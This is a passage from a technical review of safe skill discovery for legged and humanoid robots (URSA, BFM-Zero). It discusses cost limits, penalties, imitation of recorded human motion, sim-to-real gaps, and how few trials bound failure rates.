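$V$ is the expected discounted reward and $\psi$ is the expected discounted sum of the features, so $(1-\gamma)\psi$ is approximately the features' average. The first constraint keeps the behaviour close to the requested skill. The second sets a limit of zero on $C$, the safety critic's prediction of discounted future cost.

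In the main experiment, the robot was rewarded for walking forward while upright, so URSA is not completely reward-free. However, the robot had to find its own ways of walking.

URSA gets variety without a discriminator by keeping a store of up to 4,096 feature vectors and drawing new codes from near them. When the store is full and the robot produces a new vector, the agent adds it and deletes the vector closest to its nearest neighbour, so the store spreads out over what the robot can do. This resembles the nearest-neighbour estimate of state entropy. Vectors from unsafe states, such as the robot lying on its back, never enter the store, so they do not extend the range of skills.

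Two multipliers, one for each constraint, enforce the limits. They depend on the state and the skill, and both stay between 0 and 1. The policy maximizes

$$(1-\omega_1)(1-\omega_2)\,V - \omega_1(1-\omega_2)\left(\lVert(1-\gamma)\psi-w\rVert-\delta\right) - \omega_2\,C .$$

If the safety weight $\omega_2$ rises to 1, the first two terms vanish and the agent only reduces cost. Once it is safe, it can prioritize performing the skill, and then earning reward.

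A cost limit of zero still allowed some falls in the walking experiment, because the cost was 0.7 minus a measure of uprightness and was therefore negative while the robot stood straight. Suppose that uprightness is 1 when the robot stands and 0 when it lies on its side. Each step standing then has a cost of $-0.3$, and each step lying down has a cost of 0.7. Ignoring discounting, a skill could spend 30% of its time on the ground and still have a total cost of zero. In a second experiment, on following speed commands, Grillotti and colleagues replaced negative costs with zero. Time spent standing then no longer offset time on the ground, so the same limit ruled out every step with a positive cost.

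The skills URSA learned in five hours were then tested on an A1 robot with disabled joints or legs. A search method tried up to eight skills to find one that still worked. In three of the five damage scenarios, URSA did better than DayDreamer, which had learned a single way of walking. The comparison uses medians of two runs, so it is only a first indication.

The experiment provides less evidence about safety. People had to carry the robot back when it left its area, and Grillotti and colleagues do not report how often it fell or compare URSA with a version without the cost constraint. URSA's critic, like SQRL's, needs examples of falls, so the robot was probably not safe while learning, though it may have ended up with skills that mostly kept it upright.

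### BFM-Zero: penalties and human motion

The G1 humanoid robot has 29 joints, and many combinations of joint angles would make it fall or strike itself. Li and colleagues trained it in 1,024 parallel simulations, for about 192 million steps in total. They also used 40 recordings of human movement, each several minutes long, which they had adapted to the robot's body.

The method learns two functions that together predict where the robot will go, instead of using a discriminator to tell skills apart. $B(s')$ turns a state $s'$ into a list of 256 numbers, and $F(s,a,w)$ does the same for an action $a$ taken in state $s$ under the skill with code $w$. Training makes the product $F(s,a,w)^\top B(s')$ large when the robot will visit $s'$ often after that action, relative to how common $s'$ is in the training data. The developer can then compute the code for a new task without further training.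 To make the robot take a pose $s_g$, the code is $B(s_g)$. For a reward function $r$, it is the average of $r(s)B(s)$ over stored states, so states with a high reward count for more.

For each code, the policy chooses actions that maximize

$$F(s,a,w)^{\top}w + 0.05\,Q_D(s,a,w) + 0.02\,Q_R(s,a,w) .$$

The first term is the value of the action for the requested skill. $Q_D$ predicts how human the robot's future movement will look. It learns from a discriminator that is trained to distinguish the robot's movements from the recordings and rewards the robot for resembling them. Ordinary skill discovery instead rewards the policy for behavior that the discriminator can classify correctly.

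$Q_R$ predicts future penalties. They apply to

- joints near the limits of their range (weight 10);
- rolling of the ankles (4);
- feet that slip (2);
- contact between parts of the robot's own body (1);
- tilted feet (0.4);
- abrupt changes of action (0.1).

The weights do not rank the penalties by importance, because the penalized quantities have different units. The penalties on joint limits and self-contact protect the hardware most directly. Li and colleagues explain that the simulator models a joint poorly near its limit, and that running a joint there may damage the robot. The penalties on ankles and feet mainly help the robot keep its balance.

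None of these penalties is for falling, but 30% of training episodes start with the robot fallen, so it learns to get up. The real robot stayed on its feet after a kick and a hard push, and it stood up again after someone dragged it to the ground.

Removing the penalties produced the most useful result for safety. Scores in simulation hardly changed, and some improved, but the real robot became highly unstable. According to Li and colleagues, it used large motor commands that the simulator did not model accurately, and it placed its feet less precisely than in simulation. A developer who relied on the simulated scores could have removed the penalties as unnecessary. The researchers removed the penalties as a group, so it remains unclear which ones the robot needs most.

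Li and colleagues also measured how closely the robot followed six recorded motions. The distance between the actual and intended joint angles averaged 1.15 radians on the robot and 0.80 in a simulation with randomly varied physics, making it 43% higher on the robot. This is a Euclidean distance over 29 joints, which grows with the square root of their number, so dividing by $\sqrt{29}$ gives a typical error of about 12 degrees per joint on the robot and 9 in simulation. Li and colleagues instead divide the gap by 29 and consider the result, 0.0117 radians per joint, small. They suggest that part of the gap arises because the real robot started from a random pose.

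### Cost limits, penalties and recorded motion

The four methods keep their skills safe with three different devices.

| Device | Used by | What the developer supplies | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost limit | URSA | A cost function and a limit | Bad moments within an acceptable average |
| Penalties | Constrained Skill Discovery, SLAC, BFM-Zero | Harmful quantities and a weight for each | Violations that are worth their price |
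| Closeness to recorded motion | BFM-Zero | Recordings of acceptable movement | Dangers that the recordings do not show |

A cost limit suits events that people can count, such as falls and collisions, because the developer can decide how many are acceptable. A meaningful limit on jerky movement is harder to set because nobody knows how many abrupt actions a gearbox can withstand. Fewer is better, though, so the developer can penalize each one instead. The drawback, as with the fixed penalties for OpenAI's self-driving car, is that the developer finds out only after training how many violations a given penalty weight leads to. SLAC's weights worked in two environments without adjustment, so tuning may be less work than this suggests.

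Training a humanoid to imitate recorded human motion saves the developer from listing everything it should not do. But the recordings for BFM-Zero include people falling and getting up, so a robot that moves like them may still fall. Some human movements can also strain a robot's motors, and a recording of a body alone contains no information about furniture or bystanders. The robot trained without penalties was unstable even though it was trained to move like a person, which shows that imitation was not enough by itself.

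A developer could limit collisions with a cost constraint and discourage rough movement with penalties. None of the four groups compared the techniques on the same robot, and none trained a robot to maximize state entropy under a cost limit. Their results support the general idea of learning safe behaviour before the task, but are only indirect evidence for a method like CEM.

### What a real robot adds

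Experiments on a real robot involve physical contact that a simulator may omit or get wrong. Hu and colleagues say that sponges, marker traces and poured water, for example, are hard to simulate. Policies that learned the tasks only in simulation succeeded in 8 of 40 trials on their robot.

Testing on the robot also reveals other mismatches. When Li and colleagues attached a 4 kg weight to the G1's body, the previously safe code for standing on one leg led to a collision within five seconds. They then searched for a better code, without changing the skill policy, and the robot balanced for more than 15 seconds.

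Real gearboxes also wear out, unlike simulated ones, but none of the four studies measured wear. Penalties on force, acceleration and abrupt actions are reasonable guesses about what damages a machine, but an experiment of a few hours is too short to check them.

### What a few trials can show

Robot trials take time and people, so researchers usually run few of them. SLAC's 9 successes in 10 trials are compatible with a true success rate from about 55% to almost 100%, at 95% confidence. For 7 successes in 10, the range is about 35% to 93%. SLAC's advantage over SERL, which never succeeded, is still clear. But the ten trials for each task tested one finished policy from different starting positions, so they do not show how much the results would vary if the robot learned the task again.

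Small numbers are a bigger problem for rare failures. If a robot fails with probability $p$ in each of $n$ independent trials, the chance of seeing no failure is $(1-p)^n$. The largest $p$ that is still plausible at the 95% level makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

because $\ln 0.05 \approx -3$. Ten trials without a failure therefore show only that the failure rate is probably below 30% (the exact figure is 26%). To show that it is below one in a thousand, the robot needs about 3,000 trials without a failure. For very small $n$ the approximation breaks down, and the exact formula gives 78% for $n = 2$. If the ANYmal's two targets count as independent trials, its success is compatible with missing more than three targets in four.

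The same reasoning applies to time. SLAC had no unsafe events in its two table tasks, which together took 100 minutes of learning. If such events happen independently and at a constant rate, this result is compatible with a rate of up to 3 per 100 minutes, or almost two per hour. To show that a household robot has fewer than one serious accident per 1,000 hours, a developer would need to run it for 3,000 hours without one, which is 125 days of continuous operation.

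The rule's assumptions can also make the robot look safer than it is. Trials on the same day, in the same room and with the same policy are not fully independent, and a policy that is still learning may become more dangerous. The bound applies only to the test conditions, so trials at an empty table provide little evidence about safety when a child is beside it. A simulator can run thousands of trials in varied conditions overnight, but it measures the simulated robot's failure rate, and BFM-Zero did well in simulation even without its penalties.
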